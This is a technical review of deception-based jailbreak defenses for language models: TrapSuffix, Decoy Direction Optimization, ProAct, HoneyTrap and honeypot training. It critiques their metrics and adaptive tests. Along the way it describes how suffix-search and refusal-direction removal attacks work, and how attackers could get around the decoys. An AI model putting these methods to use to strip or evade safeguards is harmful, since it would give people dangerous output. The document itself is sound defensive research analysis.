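Let $\ell(S)$ be the attacker's loss for a given question, which is low when the model is likely to begin a harmful answer after suffix $S$. The first trap loss, local ordering, makes trap suffixes look better to the attacker than ordinary ones. Another, trap safety, keeps the harmful answer unlikely after a trap suffix. For one question and one pair of suffixes, they amount to

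$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \big(\ell(S') - \ell(S) + \gamma\big)_+ \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \big(l_{\mathrm{safe}} - \ell(S')\big)_+$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. With the chosen settings, $\gamma = 0.42$ and $l_{\mathrm{safe}} = 2.0$, the ordering loss vanishes once the trap suffix's loss is at least 0.42 below the ordinary suffix's. The safety loss vanishes once the trap suffix's loss is at least 2.0.

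The ordering loss therefore pushes $\ell(S')$ down while the safety loss pushes it up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary suffix has a loss of 1.5 and the trap suffix 1.8. The ordering loss is $1.8 - 1.5 + 0.42 = 0.72$ and the safety loss is $2.0 - 1.8 = 0.2$, for a total of 0.92. If training lowers the trap suffix's loss to 1.6, the ordering loss falls to 0.52 and the safety loss rises to 0.4, so the total is still 0.92. The total can fall only if the ordinary suffix's loss rises. Both losses reach zero when the trap suffix's loss is at least 2.0 and the ordinary suffix's loss is at least 0.42 above that of the trap suffix.

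Together, these two losses train the model to make the harmful answer unlikely after either kind of suffix, which is close to adversarial training. Du and colleagues write that none of their losses is explicitly designed to raise the attacker's loss, but judging by the arithmetic, this pair seems to raise it.

The third loss, gradient attraction, works on the estimates that GCG uses to shortlist replacement tokens:

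$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \Big(G[v^*] - \min_{v \neq v^*} G[v] + \delta\Big)_+$$

Here $G[v]$ is the gradient entry for token $v$, and a smaller entry means a more promising replacement. The loss is zero only when the trap token $v^*$ has an entry smaller than every other token's by at least $\delta = 0.19$, which puts it at the top of GCG's shortlist. But GCG keeps the trap token only if it lowers the actual loss, which the ordering loss is meant to ensure.

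The last loss exploits attacks that stop as soon as the model's answer contains no refusal phrase such as "I cannot":

$$\mathcal{L}_4 = \big(\ell_N(S') - \ell(S') + \tau\big)_+$$

The term $\ell_N(S')$ is the loss for a harmless answer $N$ that isn't worded as a refusal, and $\tau = 0.95$. After a trap suffix, the model should be more likely to give this answer than the harmful one. An attack that counts any answer other than a refusal as success will then stop and report a suffix that does not work.

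TrapSuffix thus targets three of the signals an attack search relies on: the gradient, the shape of the loss and the stopping rule.

### What counts as a defended attack

Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They used the same requests as the harmful questions in training and describe no separate test set. Their results therefore can't show whether the protection extends to questions the model wasn't trained on.

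The evaluation used five attacks. GCG and a faster variant, Probe, follow gradients. AutoDAN evolves its suffixes with a genetic algorithm, and JSAA uses simulated annealing, a kind of random search. The fifth, Transfer, searches for suffixes that also work on other models, but the main test ran it against the defended model itself. GCG ran for 500 steps with 64 candidates each, or 32,000 evaluations, an eighth as many as Zou and colleagues used.

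GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. Answers that included "explicitly prohibited or unsafe content" without fully carrying out the request scored 4 and did not count.

The attack success rate then leaves out every jailbreak that the defender can trace. For a prompt $P$, the traceability score $\Phi(P)$ is the share of its tokens that are trap tokens, and

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{prompt } P_i \text{ causes a jailbreak and } \Phi(P_i) \le \alpha\big]$$

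Because the threshold $\alpha$ was 0, a single trap token was enough for a jailbreak to count as defended, even if the model gave the full harmful answer.

This metric is reasonable in one respect, because looking for trap tokens takes about 0.0002 seconds, so a service could check each prompt before answering and block those that contain one. The guard models that Du and colleagues used for comparison also get credit for attacks they block. The best of these matched TrapSuffix's result but needed thousands of megabytes of extra memory. If the tracing works as a filter, though, it needs to be tested like any other filter, including for how often it flags ordinary text and how easily an attacker can avoid it.

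The false-alarm rate differs between models. To set the threshold, the researchers took the 80th percentile of traceability scores on ordinary text from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. This was zero for all three models. On Vicuna, however, the 90th percentile was 0.01, so at least a tenth of the ordinary texts contained a trap. At least 30% of random token sequences did too, so a trap in a working suffix for Vicuna could easily be there by chance.

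A fingerprint is also useful only to someone who can see the prompt. A company that hosts a model can inspect prompts, but its users usually cannot compute the gradients that GCG needs. People who download a model can run GCG on it, but nobody checks their prompts. The fingerprint is therefore most useful when an attacker searches for a suffix on a public copy of a defended model and then tries it on a hosted version.

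### Counting the real jailbreaks

Du and colleagues list 124 real jailbreaks against the defended models, of which 109 contained a trap token, leaving 15 untraced. They don't say how many attempts these came from, but it was probably all 1,500 (five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each). For that many attempts, the published success rates imply 16 untraced jailbreaks, one more than the list gives. The difference is in the Probe attack, and the counts for every other attack match.

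On that reading, the results for each attack are as follows, with 300 attempts per row.

| Attack | Jailbreaks without the defense | Jailbreaks with TrapSuffix | Of these, with a trap token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 4 |
| Probe | 91 | 5 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 3 |
| JSAA | 256 | 15 | 10 |
| Transfer | 208 | 91 | 91 |
| All attacks | 800 | 124 | 109 |

Real jailbreaks fell from 53% of attempts to about 8%, and untraced jailbreaks were about 1% of attempts. The paper's conclusion says the average success rate fell below 0.01%, which appears to be a mistake because the measured value was the fraction 0.01, or 1%.

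The fall from 53% to 8% is large, and for four of the attacks it was larger, from 49% to under 3%. The exception is Transfer, which jailbroke the defended models in 30% of attempts but had a reported success rate of zero because all of those prompts contained a trap token. Du and colleagues write that Transfer suffixes found on the defended models consistently fail on those same models, which can be true only if jailbreaks traced by their trap tokens count as failures.

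Most of the traceable jailbreaks also came from Transfer. Overall, 87.9% of jailbreaks were traceable, but without Transfer the figure is 18 of 33, or 55%. Transfer ran with 50 training prompts, which suggests that it optimized each suffix over many requests. If so, its 91 jailbreaks may come from only a few suffixes, and a handful of trap tokens could account for all of them.

Suffixes found on a defended model can still work on other models. Those that the Transfer attack found on the defended Qwen jailbroke another open model, Yi-1.5-9B, in 51% of cases, compared with 25% for those it found on the original Qwen. The average difference across seven other models was much smaller. The suffixes from the defended Qwen contained trap tokens, but operators of other models could use these to detect the suffixes only if they knew which tokens to look for.

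### Attackers who know about the traps

Two adaptive tests used GCG on Qwen. In one, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the trap tokens and avoided them. No attack succeeded on any of the 25 requests, regardless of how many trap tokens the attacker knew. The share of final suffixes containing a trap token fell from 64% to zero as the attacker knew more of them.

In the other, the attacker knew every trap token and ran the search for longer. Nothing succeeded here either:

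| GCG steps | Average final loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

Each doubling of the step budget lowered the loss by about the same amount, 0.12, so the search had not leveled off by 4,000 steps. An attacker who ran more steps might have made further progress, although a lower loss doesn't always make a jailbreak more likely. Du and colleagues conclude instead that extra steps mostly add computation because the search can't escape the deceptive minima.

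The test with 25 requests is also small for an attack this weak. In another experiment of the same size, GCG succeeded on only 4 of 25 requests (16%) with no defense. Comparing that with 0 of 25 gives a p-value of about 0.11 in Fisher's exact test, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in nine if the defense had no effect.

In the main results, ordinary GCG does worse against TrapSuffix. Its jailbreaks on Qwen fell from 28 in 100 attempts to at most four, assuming every traced GCG jailbreak came from that model. The adaptive test was supposed to show whether knowing the traps helps an attacker, but GCG was a poor choice for it, because JSAA had succeeded on 94% of requests against the undefended Qwen and Transfer on 89%. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't robust if it fails against any adaptive version of the attack cycle, so GCG's failure alone is weak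 evidence that TrapSuffix is robust.

Transfer would have been the most informative attack to adapt. All 91 of its jailbreaks count as defended only because they contain trap tokens. A very small change would ban those tokens from the search, but nobody appears to have tried it. If Transfer still succeeded as often without them, its reported success rate would rise from zero to 30%, though the ban might also make the attack fail.

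AutoDAN needs a different adaptation because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Under TrapSuffix, every success it declared on Qwen and Llama was false, as were 96% on Vicuna. This is the clearest evidence that TrapSuffix can mislead an attacker, who could however replace the refusal check with a judge that reads the answer. JSAA already used GPT-4 as its judge, and its jailbreaks still fell from 256 to 15, so false successes from a crude check can't explain the whole effect.

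### Do the decoys stop the search?

Du and colleagues removed the trap losses one or two at a time to find out what each contributes. They ran GCG on 25 requests against each of the ten resulting versions, and it never succeeded.

The idea that searches fail because they end at trap tokens does not easily explain some of these results. With all four losses in place, all 25 final suffixes failed, but only 6 contained a trap token. When the researchers removed either the ordering loss or the loss that encourages harmless non-refusals, all the suffixes still failed, and none contained a trap token.

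Planting more traps did not reliably catch more searches. The share of suffixes containing a trap token was 12% with 50 traps, 24% with 100 and 4% with 400, while the success rate stayed at zero. By contrast, Le and colleagues had found that planting more trapdoor words in DARCY, a text classifier, made attacks much easier to detect.

Du and colleagues explain the zero success rates differently. They argue that the losses together make the attacker's whole loss surface rugged and full of deceptive minima, so a search could get stuck without selecting a trap token. They support this with a plot of GCG's path, which keeps changing direction across an uneven surface. This is possible, but a flattened plot of a token search can't show whether working suffixes still exist.

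A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning made the model less likely to answer these questions. The ordering and safety losses together raise the attacker's loss, and training used the test questions. Consistent with this, in the versions with trap losses removed, GCG's loss stayed above its level on the undefended model throughout the search. A search caught by a decoy should instead reach a low loss and still fail.

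Another plot shows the attacker's loss as a fraction of its starting value. By that measure, the loss fell further on the defended models than on the undefended ones. Decoys could explain this, since they would let the search lower the loss without finding a jailbreak. But the plot would look the same if training had raised the starting loss and the search had then reversed part of the increase.

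The experiments can't separate these explanations because every version kept at least two of the trap losses. No version was fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions, which would show how much any small change to the model disrupts these attacks. Suffixes that Transfer found on the original models scored zero on the defended ones, but such suffixes can be fragile, and ordinary fine-tuning might have broken them too. Another useful comparison would be a model trained to refuse the same questions after random suffixes. If it did as well as TrapSuffix, the fingerprint would be the only benefit the traps add.

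The evidence about the fingerprint is uneven as well. Du and colleagues conclude that tracing is stable only when all four losses are used together, because across 25 requests the full version left trap tokens in six suffixes (24%) and the reduced versions in at most three (12%). But removing the ordering loss alone gave no suffixes with trap tokens, while removing both the ordering and safety losses gave three, so differences of this size may well be noise. In the adaptive test, 64% of suffixes contained a trap token even though the attacker avoided a fifth of those tokens. That is far more than the 24% found when the attacker avoided none, and Du and colleagues do not explain the gap.

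### The classifier warning signs

The five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed for image classifiers are of little help here. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. On the defended Qwen, JSAA, which doesn't use gradients, produced five untraced jailbreaks, while GCG, which does, produced none. But JSAA was also far stronger than GCG before the defense, so the defense may not explain the gap. On Vicuna, GCG produced five untraced jailbreaks and JSAA produced none.

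Another sign of a disrupted search is that allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate. Running GCG for 4,000 steps instead of 1,000 made no difference to its success, but this is only a loose parallel, because extra steps give the search more time without allowing any new suffixes. Allowing longer suffixes would be a closer test, but Du and colleagues do not report one for GCG. They also report no unlimited embedding attack, which would have checked more directly for a disrupted search.

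A defense could show none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients and still use decoys, since gradient attacks worked normally on the trapdoored classifiers of Shan and colleagues. The equivalent of Carlini's attack on those classifiers would be to ban trap tokens and use an objective that scores the model's whole answer. The adaptive tests banned the tokens but kept GCG's usual loss, which the decoys target.

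### A decoy defense against refusal removal

No outside group appears to have published a test of TrapSuffix, and no other published defense seems to plant decoys for suffix search in a chat model. The closest recent defense, from *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), protects open models by planting decoys for attackers who try to remove a model's ability to refuse. These attackers change the model's activations or weights instead of searching for a prompt, but a false signal can mislead them too.

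The standard attack runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts and compares the average activations $h$:

$$d = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmless}], \qquad h \leftarrow h - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top} h$$

The difference $d$ usually points along the direction the model uses to represent refusal, and $\hat{d}$ is $d$ scaled to length 1. Removing this direction from the activations as the model runs makes the model rarely refuse but otherwise changes it little.

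Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) rewrites a few little-used neurons so that they respond when the refusal signal is present and add a large signal at right angles to it. The difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts then consists mostly of the decoy, so an attacker who removes that difference removes mostly the decoy instead of the refusal signal. The defender adjusts the decoys by simulating the attack and penalizing any change it makes to the model's answers. This takes about two minutes on one GPU per choice of settings.

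Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how far the attacker's direction can overlap with the refusal direction. For the simplest attack it is

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma - \rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the decoy, $\rho$ the strength of everything else in the difference, and $\rho_R$ the part of that which lies along refusal. The bound holds when the decoy is stronger than the rest. If the decoy has strength 10 and the only other signal is refusal, with strength 1, the overlap is at most 1/9.

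Removing the attacker's direction can delete the refusal signal even when the overlap is small. If a harmful prompt's activations differ from a harmless prompt's by exactly 10 units of decoy and 1 unit of refusal, the attacker's direction is proportional to that whole difference, so removing it deletes both signals. The ratio of decoy to refusal varies across real prompts because the decoy grows roughly with the square of a strong refusal signal. Testing is needed to determine whether the refusal signal remains.

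The experiments link the effect to the decoys much more clearly than the TrapSuffix experiments do. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests after the standard attack, averaged over three judges and four versions of the attack.

| Version of the defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.1% |
| Random decoys, not optimized | 72.3% |
| Optimized without simulating the attack | 43.2% |
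| Full DDO | 1.8% |

The random decoys barely helped, so editing a few neurons can't by itself explain the result. Dropping the simulated attack also removed much of the protection, as expected if the defense works by misleading the attacker's estimate.

An adaptive attacker did far better by estimating a direction, removing it and estimating again on the altered model, up to eight times. The highest success rate was 65% against a version of DDO with more varied decoys, designed to resist such attacks. The attack also damaged the model, whose score on a test of conversation quality had fallen to 5.82 out of 10 by the eighth round, compared with 7.89 for the original. Of the defenses that require full training, the best did not do much better, allowing 58%, and circuit breakers allowed 75%. Muhamed and colleagues also assumed an attacker who does not fine-tune the model and has no copy of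 the original.

DDO's results are also a reason to be cautious about GCG results. Although DDO's decoys were not built for suffix search, GCG's success rate on the defended Llama fell from 27.7% to 1.7%. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites prompts in ordinary language, fell only from 55.1% to 37.5%. Changing a model can therefore defeat an ordinary GCG search without planting any decoy suffixes, so GCG's failures against TrapSuffix are weak evidence that the traps caused them.

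## Fake successes that stop automated red-teaming

TrapSuffix often fooled AutoDAN, which checks answers only for refusal phrases. Attacks such as PAIR are harder to fool because their judge is a language model that reads the whole answer. ProAct, a defense that Zhao and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, is designed to fool such judges too. It sends suspected attackers fake successes, or misdirection responses, so that the attack stops early with a prompt that doesn't work.

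### How ProAct writes a fake

ProAct adds three components to the protected model, each of them a prompted language model.

1. The first decides when to step in. In the original version, an analyzer reads the request and the conversation so far, decides whether the intent is malicious and names the topic. It takes several votes, and votes again if neither verdict leads by at least two. The revision includes a judge that checks whether the protected model refused, and sums up the topic of a malicious request in at most five words.
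2. The second, called the defender, writes the fake. It sees the topic but not the request, which makes it less likely to answer the request by accident. Many of its fakes are strings of emoji, hexadecimal digits or Base64 text, with a note claiming that they encode the requested instructions.
3. The third is a surrogate judge, which stands in for the attacker's judge. If it finds no specific harmful information in the fake, it gives its reasons and the defender tries again. ProAct sends the first fake that the surrogate accepts, or the last one if the attempts run out.

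When Zhao and colleagues tested the defender and surrogate alone, 91% of the fakes were eventually accepted, after an average of 1.9 attempts.

Their formal goal combines the attacker's judge $S_j$ with the true standard $S_g$, both of which score a harmful answer 1 and any other 0. The defender chooses the system $\mathcal{T}$, which turns each prompt $p$ in the attacker's set $P_A$ into an answer, to maximize

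$$\mathbb{E}_{p \in P_A}\big[S_j(\mathcal{T}(p))\,(1 - S_g(\mathcal{T}(p)))\big]$$

A plain refusal scores 0 because the attacker's judge rejects it, and a truly harmful answer also scores 0 because $S_g$ is 1. Taken literally, the objective gives no reason to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. In practice, the fakes stay harmless because the defender never sees the request.

### Results by attack

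Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four sets of harmful requests and four attacks. PAIR, TAP and DAGR each look for a single prompt that works. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan a conversation and adjust it as the target replies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without and with ProAct on 100 requests from AIR-Bench, a set based on regulations and company policies.

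| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 75% → 0% | 74% → 0% | 16% → 0% | 76% → 2% | 7% → 0% | 75% → 1% |
| TAP | 84% → 3% | 85% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 2% | 13% → 0% | 83% → 0% |
| DAGR | 96% → 56% | 92% → 41% | 83% → 32% | 92% → 32% | 91% → 38% | 85% → 37% |
| X-Teaming | 95% → 63% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 59% | 95% → 75% | 89% → 28% | 96% → 71% |

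These figures come from the original version. In the revision, PAIR and TAP almost stop working, but the two stronger attacks do not. X-Teaming still succeeds on 74% to 80% of AIR-Bench requests on three models, possibly because its conversations start with requests that look innocent, so the protected model answers them normally.

One of the paper's headline results is probably a mistake. The paper reports that ProAct cut TAP's success rate on GPT-OSS from 78% to 2% on HarmBench, but on the other three benchmarks TAP succeeded against undefended GPT-OSS at most 13% of the time. The HarmBench results for GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini appear to have been swapped.

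Zhao and colleagues also used ProAct's analyzer as an ordinary filter that refuses malicious requests. Comparing this filter with ProAct gives an idea of how much the fakes add. Against X-Teaming on GPT-4.1-mini, they added little or nothing:

| Requests | Analyzer with refusals | ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 60% | 70% |
| JailbreakBench | 66% | 67% |
| AIR-Bench | 78% | 71% |

The fake successes made a large difference on GPT-OSS. In a run with 3,817 AIR-Bench requests, X-Teaming succeeded on 88.7% without a defense, 86.6% with the analyzer alone and 29.7% with ProAct. The fakes also lowered DAGR's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini by 14 to 29 percentage points across the same three sets.

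An ordinary output filter, AutoDefense, stopped the X-Teaming attack better than ProAct did. With GPT-4.1-mini on AIR-Bench, X-Teaming succeeded on 26% of requests with the filter, 71% with ProAct and none with both. Another attack, DAGR, still succeeded on 35% with both. However, ProAct adds only about 380 tokens to an ordinary request, while the filter adds about 3,700.

### What counted as a success

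Zhao and colleagues say they took their attack success rates from the attack programs' own reports. A program that accepts a fake reports a success, so if they had used the reports unchanged, ProAct would have raised the measured success rate. They must have removed or rescored the fakes, but they do not explain how.

The easiest way would be to count all of ProAct's answers as harmless. This is probably right in most cases, but it assumes that no fake contains anything usable. Soosahabi and Namsani were more careful with their own misdirection defense, CMPE. They confirmed that the fakes were harmless, then had two other models classify every remaining answer that the attacker's judge had accepted. They read the answers on which the models disagreed. Undefended models need such checks too, because attackers' judges also make mistakes there and can overstate the attack success rate without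 the defense.

### Robustness that depends on stopping

Zhao and colleagues report that, on average, 69% of successful defenses on AIR-Bench came from early stopping, in which the attacker's judge accepted a fake and ended the run. The plain average of the figures they list is about 74%. The share ranged from 73% to 88% for PAIR and TAP, from 79% to 95% for X-Teaming, and from 29% to 56% for DAGR.

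These percentages measure how the runs ended, not how many jailbreaks early stopping prevented. Without a defense, TAP succeeded on only 2% of requests against Llama-3-8B. With ProAct, 84% of the successful defenses on that model ended at a fake success, but nearly all of those attacks would have failed anyway.

When an attack would have succeeded later, the fake protects the model only if the attacker stops. Suppose that every attempt has a chance $p$ of producing a real jailbreak and a chance $f$ of producing a fake that the judge accepts. An attacker who stops at the first accepted answer gets a real jailbreak within $N$ attempts with probability

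$$\frac{p}{p+f}\Big(1-(1-p-f)^N\Big)$$

An attacker who uses all $N$ attempts gets at least one real jailbreak with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With invented values of $p = 0.05$, $f = 0.6$ and $N = 20$, an attacker who stops at the first apparent success gets a real jailbreak 7.7% of the time, while one who uses all 20 attempts against the same model and defense gets one 64% of the time. The defense still makes the second attack harder, because the attacker has to pick out the real jailbreak from about 12 fakes. But an ASR of 7.7% would be a poor guide to what an attacker can make the model produce.

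Zhao and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who keeps searching after an apparent success. The closest they come to an adaptive test is using a stronger judge. They had a judge score 100 fakes from PAIR runs on a scale from 1 (no compliance) to 5 (full and detailed compliance). The average score was 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 4.52 with GPT-5.

The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini for the attacker, the attacker's judge and ProAct's own components, so ProAct was testing its fakes on the same model that they later had to fool. The GPT-5 score suggests that the fakes work on other judges too.

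A judge adapted to ProAct would be a harder test. An attacker could have the judge decode any encoded text, or reject encoded answers unless encoding was requested in the prompt. The second rule would probably reject few real jailbreaks. ProAct could respond with fakes in plain language, but those need detail that is convincing yet useless to the attacker.

The paper also argues that refusals help attackers improve their prompts. In an experiment with PAIR and an input filter, 12% of attacks had succeeded after one step, 36% after three, 80% after four and 100% after five. These percentages cover only successful attacks, according to the table's caption, so they had to reach 100%. They would also have risen if PAIR had ignored the refusals and kept trying. Still, 88% of these jailbreaks came after the first step, and an attacker who accepted a fake success at that point would have missed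 them.

### HoneyTrap: keeping the attacker busy

ProAct tries to end an attack quickly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, try to prolong it, so that the attacker wastes time and money on a conversation that leads nowhere. Their defense, published in January 2026, has four language-model agents:

- The Threat Interceptor waits briefly and gives a vague answer.
- The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding answers that suggest the attacker is close to success but contain nothing useful.
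- The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and reports which strategy the attacker seems to be using.
- The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' answers and adjusts how strongly the defense responds.

Li and colleagues built a dataset, MTJ-Pro, with 100 attack conversations and 100 ordinary ones, each 3 to 10 turns long. The attacks use seven strategies, including role play, gradual changes of topic and arguments with false premises. A language-model judge scores every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and an attack succeeds if any answer in the conversation scores 4 or more.

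The researchers also introduced two new measures. The mislead success rate (MSR) is the share of conversations with at least one answer that scores exactly 2, which they treat as the mark of a misleading answer. Attack resource consumption (ARC) is the average number of tokens used per conversation:

$$\mathrm{MSR} = \frac{|\{d \in D : \exists\, r \in d,\ s(r) = 2\}|}{|D|} \qquad \mathrm{ARC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{R} T_{i,j}$$

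Here $D$ is the set of conversations, $s(r)$ is the score of answer $r$, and $T_{i,j}$ is the number of tokens in turn $j$ of conversation $i$. The table compares HoneyTrap with the best result from four defenses that add instructions to the prompt.

| Model | ASR, best other defense | ASR, HoneyTrap | MSR, best other defense | MSR, HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 53.0% |
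| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 32.0% | 67.0% |

HoneyTrap has the lowest ASR on every model, though on the two GPT models its lead is only five or six conversations in 100. The lead also depends on the judge. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a DeepSeek model as judge, Self-Reminder, which just reminds the model to behave responsibly, had an ASR of 2% and HoneyTrap had 7%. With human judges, Self-Reminder had 5% and HoneyTrap 6%. The paper nevertheless states that HoneyTrap had the lowest ASR under all judges.

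These experiments can't show whether HoneyTrap misleads attackers, because the attack conversations are scripted. The attacker sends the same next message whether the last answer was a refusal, a decoy or a real jailbreak. Without an attack search, there is no feedback to corrupt and no stopping rule to trigger. The low ASR means that the agents rarely gave harmful answers to these messages, which is useful but is the goal of any defense.

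The mislead success rate doesn't fill this gap. It measures how harmful an answer looks to the researchers' judge, and a score of only 2 out of 5 is enough to count. An attacker with a similar judge would treat such an answer as a failure and keep going. ProAct's fakes, by contrast, averaged more than 4.5 on a comparable scale. One conversation can also count toward both measures if one answer scores 2 and a later one scores 4. The scale itself is puzzling, because the judge gave ordinary conversations an average score of 3.85, just below the threshold for harm.

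The evidence on wasted resources is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap used 38.7% to 62.3% more tokens than other defenses on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they also give an overall improvement of 149% and say that attackers need 19.8 times the computation. They don't reconcile these figures. If the attacker's messages were scripted here as well, the extra tokens came from HoneyTrap's longer answers, which use the defender's computation.

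Delays probably don't hinder an automated attacker much, because HoneyTrap takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange and an attacker can run many conversations at once. The defended models got average helpfulness scores between 7.06 and 8.39, but the paper gives no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, so the defense's effect on ordinary users is unclear.

Li and colleagues do report a test they call adaptive. They rewrote the harmful requests as single prompts, using four of the seven strategies, and HoneyTrap kept the attack success rate between 2% and 17%. This tests whether the defense works without a long conversation to analyze. It is not adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense, because nobody designed the prompts around HoneyTrap's decoys. An adaptive attacker might learn to recognize vague technical answers, abandon the conversation and start again with different wording.

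### Using bait to reveal intent

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) uses bait to find out what a user wants. A fine-tuned Llama-3 8B model adds a follow-up question to the protected model's answer to tempt an attacker into making a more explicit request. A filter rewrites any part of the answer that someone could act on.

Wu and colleagues report that the system stopped 98.05% of attacks on GPT-4o, while the model's own safeguards stopped 19.96%. They used one dataset and one attack method, and describe the paper as a simple preprint without large-scale measurements. The dataset contains no harmless requests, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

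Their score for bait quality also has a flaw. It combines attractiveness $A$, where 0 means that the user took the bait, with feasibility $F$, where 1 means that the answer contains usable harmful instructions:

$$\mathrm{HUS} = \frac{2AF}{A+F}$$

Low values of $A$ and $F$ are both good, but a low score does not always mean good bait. If every user takes the bait, $A$ is 0 and so is the score, even if the answer gives full instructions. Wu and colleagues also report $A$ (0.08) and $F$ (0.075) separately, and these values are more informative than the score.

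*HoneyRoute* (2026) extends the approach by moving the deception to the servers that distribute requests among models. These servers send suspicious traffic to a separate honeypot model.

### Training models to give useless answers

All of these defenses leave the protected model unchanged, so an attacker who gets past the fakes gets a harmful answer as useful as before. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, instead train the model so that it tends to give poor answers when a jailbreak works.

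One defense is based on the observation that jailbroken models usually give usable harmful content, and that more harmful answers tend to have a higher probability than less harmful ones. To change this, the defense uses a collection of 5,000 "honeypots", answers that automated judges often flag as harmful but that have little practical use. For example, one honeypot responds to a request for help with hate mail by recommending invisible stamps and whispering to a paper airplane. Four automated judges classified it as harmful, but a person did not.

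The training uses an existing defense, such as circuit breakers, to teach the model to avoid both honeypots and truly harmful answers. It then adds a preference loss based on direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another. Ideally the model gives a safe answer, but if the main defense fails, this loss makes it slightly favor the useless honeypot over the harmful answer.

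Pandey and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On Qwen3 8B, adding honeypots to the training slightly lowered the ordinary attack success rate (ASR). It also lowered the "operational" ASR, which counts only answers that someone could use, and human annotators found the answers less actionable and often nonsensical. *Training with Honeypots* reports that, on average across several models, defenses and attacks, fewer attacks succeeded and the remaining answers were less useful, while the models maintained their performance on normal tasks.

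This could reduce harm even if the attacker recognizes every honeypot. An attacker's chance of getting something usable from one attempt is

$$P(\text{usable}) = P(\text{jailbreak}) \times P(\text{usable} \mid \text{jailbreak})$$

ProAct changes neither factor for an attempt that reaches the protected model. It relies on the attacker stopping before such an attempt succeeds. Honeypot training aims to lower the second factor. Even an attacker who recognizes that an answer is nonsense has to try again.

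However, an attacker may succeed by trying again. Suppose training lowers the chance that a jailbreak produces a usable answer from 80% to 10% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, someone who uses the same jailbreak 20 times still has an 88% chance of getting at least one usable answer. An attack search could also aim for useful answers directly, for example by using Geisler and colleagues' objective with a judge that scores honeypots low.

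To show that the training reduces harm from a persistent attacker, testers would therefore have to measure the best answer the attacker finds within a fixed number of attempts. They would need to compare the same model and defense with and without the honeypot loss, and let the attacker discard honeypots and keep searching. Subject experts would have to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and say how much each adds to what an attacker could easily find elsewhere.

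The usual automated judges can't do this rating, because most of them mistake honeypots for harmful answers. If training replaced every usable answer with a honeypot, the measured ASR might not change even though the harm had almost disappeared. Pandey and colleagues find that large judges are accurate but too slow for routine use. They may still be practical for an attacker who wants only a few usable answers.

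## How much fake successes cost an attacker who checks results

Fake successes protect a model from an attacker who stops at the first one, but an attacker can check results before relying on them. Soosahabi and Namsani model this attacker and conclude that misdirection limits the attack success rate. This limit applies to a fixed number of checks and rises toward 100% as the attacker makes more of them.

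### The model

The modeled attack runs in cycles. In each cycle the attack sends $N$ prompts, an automated judge picks out the answers that look like successes, and the attacker verifies some of them, for example by reading them. The cycle succeeds if at least one verified answer is a real jailbreak. Four quantities matter most:

- $\beta_D$ is the defense's miss rate, the share of harmful answers that its detector lets through.
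- $\beta_A$ is the judge's miss rate, the share of harmful answers that the attacker's judge rejects.
- $\gamma_A$ is the share of misdirection responses that the judge accepts as successes.
- $K$ is the number of accepted answers that the attacker can verify.

Soosahabi and Namsani take the worst case for the defender, in which every prompt would draw a harmful answer from the model if the detector did not step in. With $\beta_D = 0.05$, $\beta_A = 0.03$ and $\gamma_A = 0.71$, each attempt then has four possible outcomes:

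| Detector | Attacker's judge | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the harmful answer | Accepts it | 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485 |
| Misses the harmful answer | Rejects it | 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 |
| Catches it and sends a fake | Accepts the fake | 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.6745 |
| Catches it and sends a fake | Rejects the fake | 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.2755 |

If the defense sends a plain refusal instead of a fake, the model assumes that the judge always recognizes it. Every accepted answer is then a real jailbreak, so one check is enough, and the attacker only has to wait for the first acceptance. With independent attempts, the chance of success is

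$$1 - \big(1 - \beta_D(1-\beta_A)\big)^N$$

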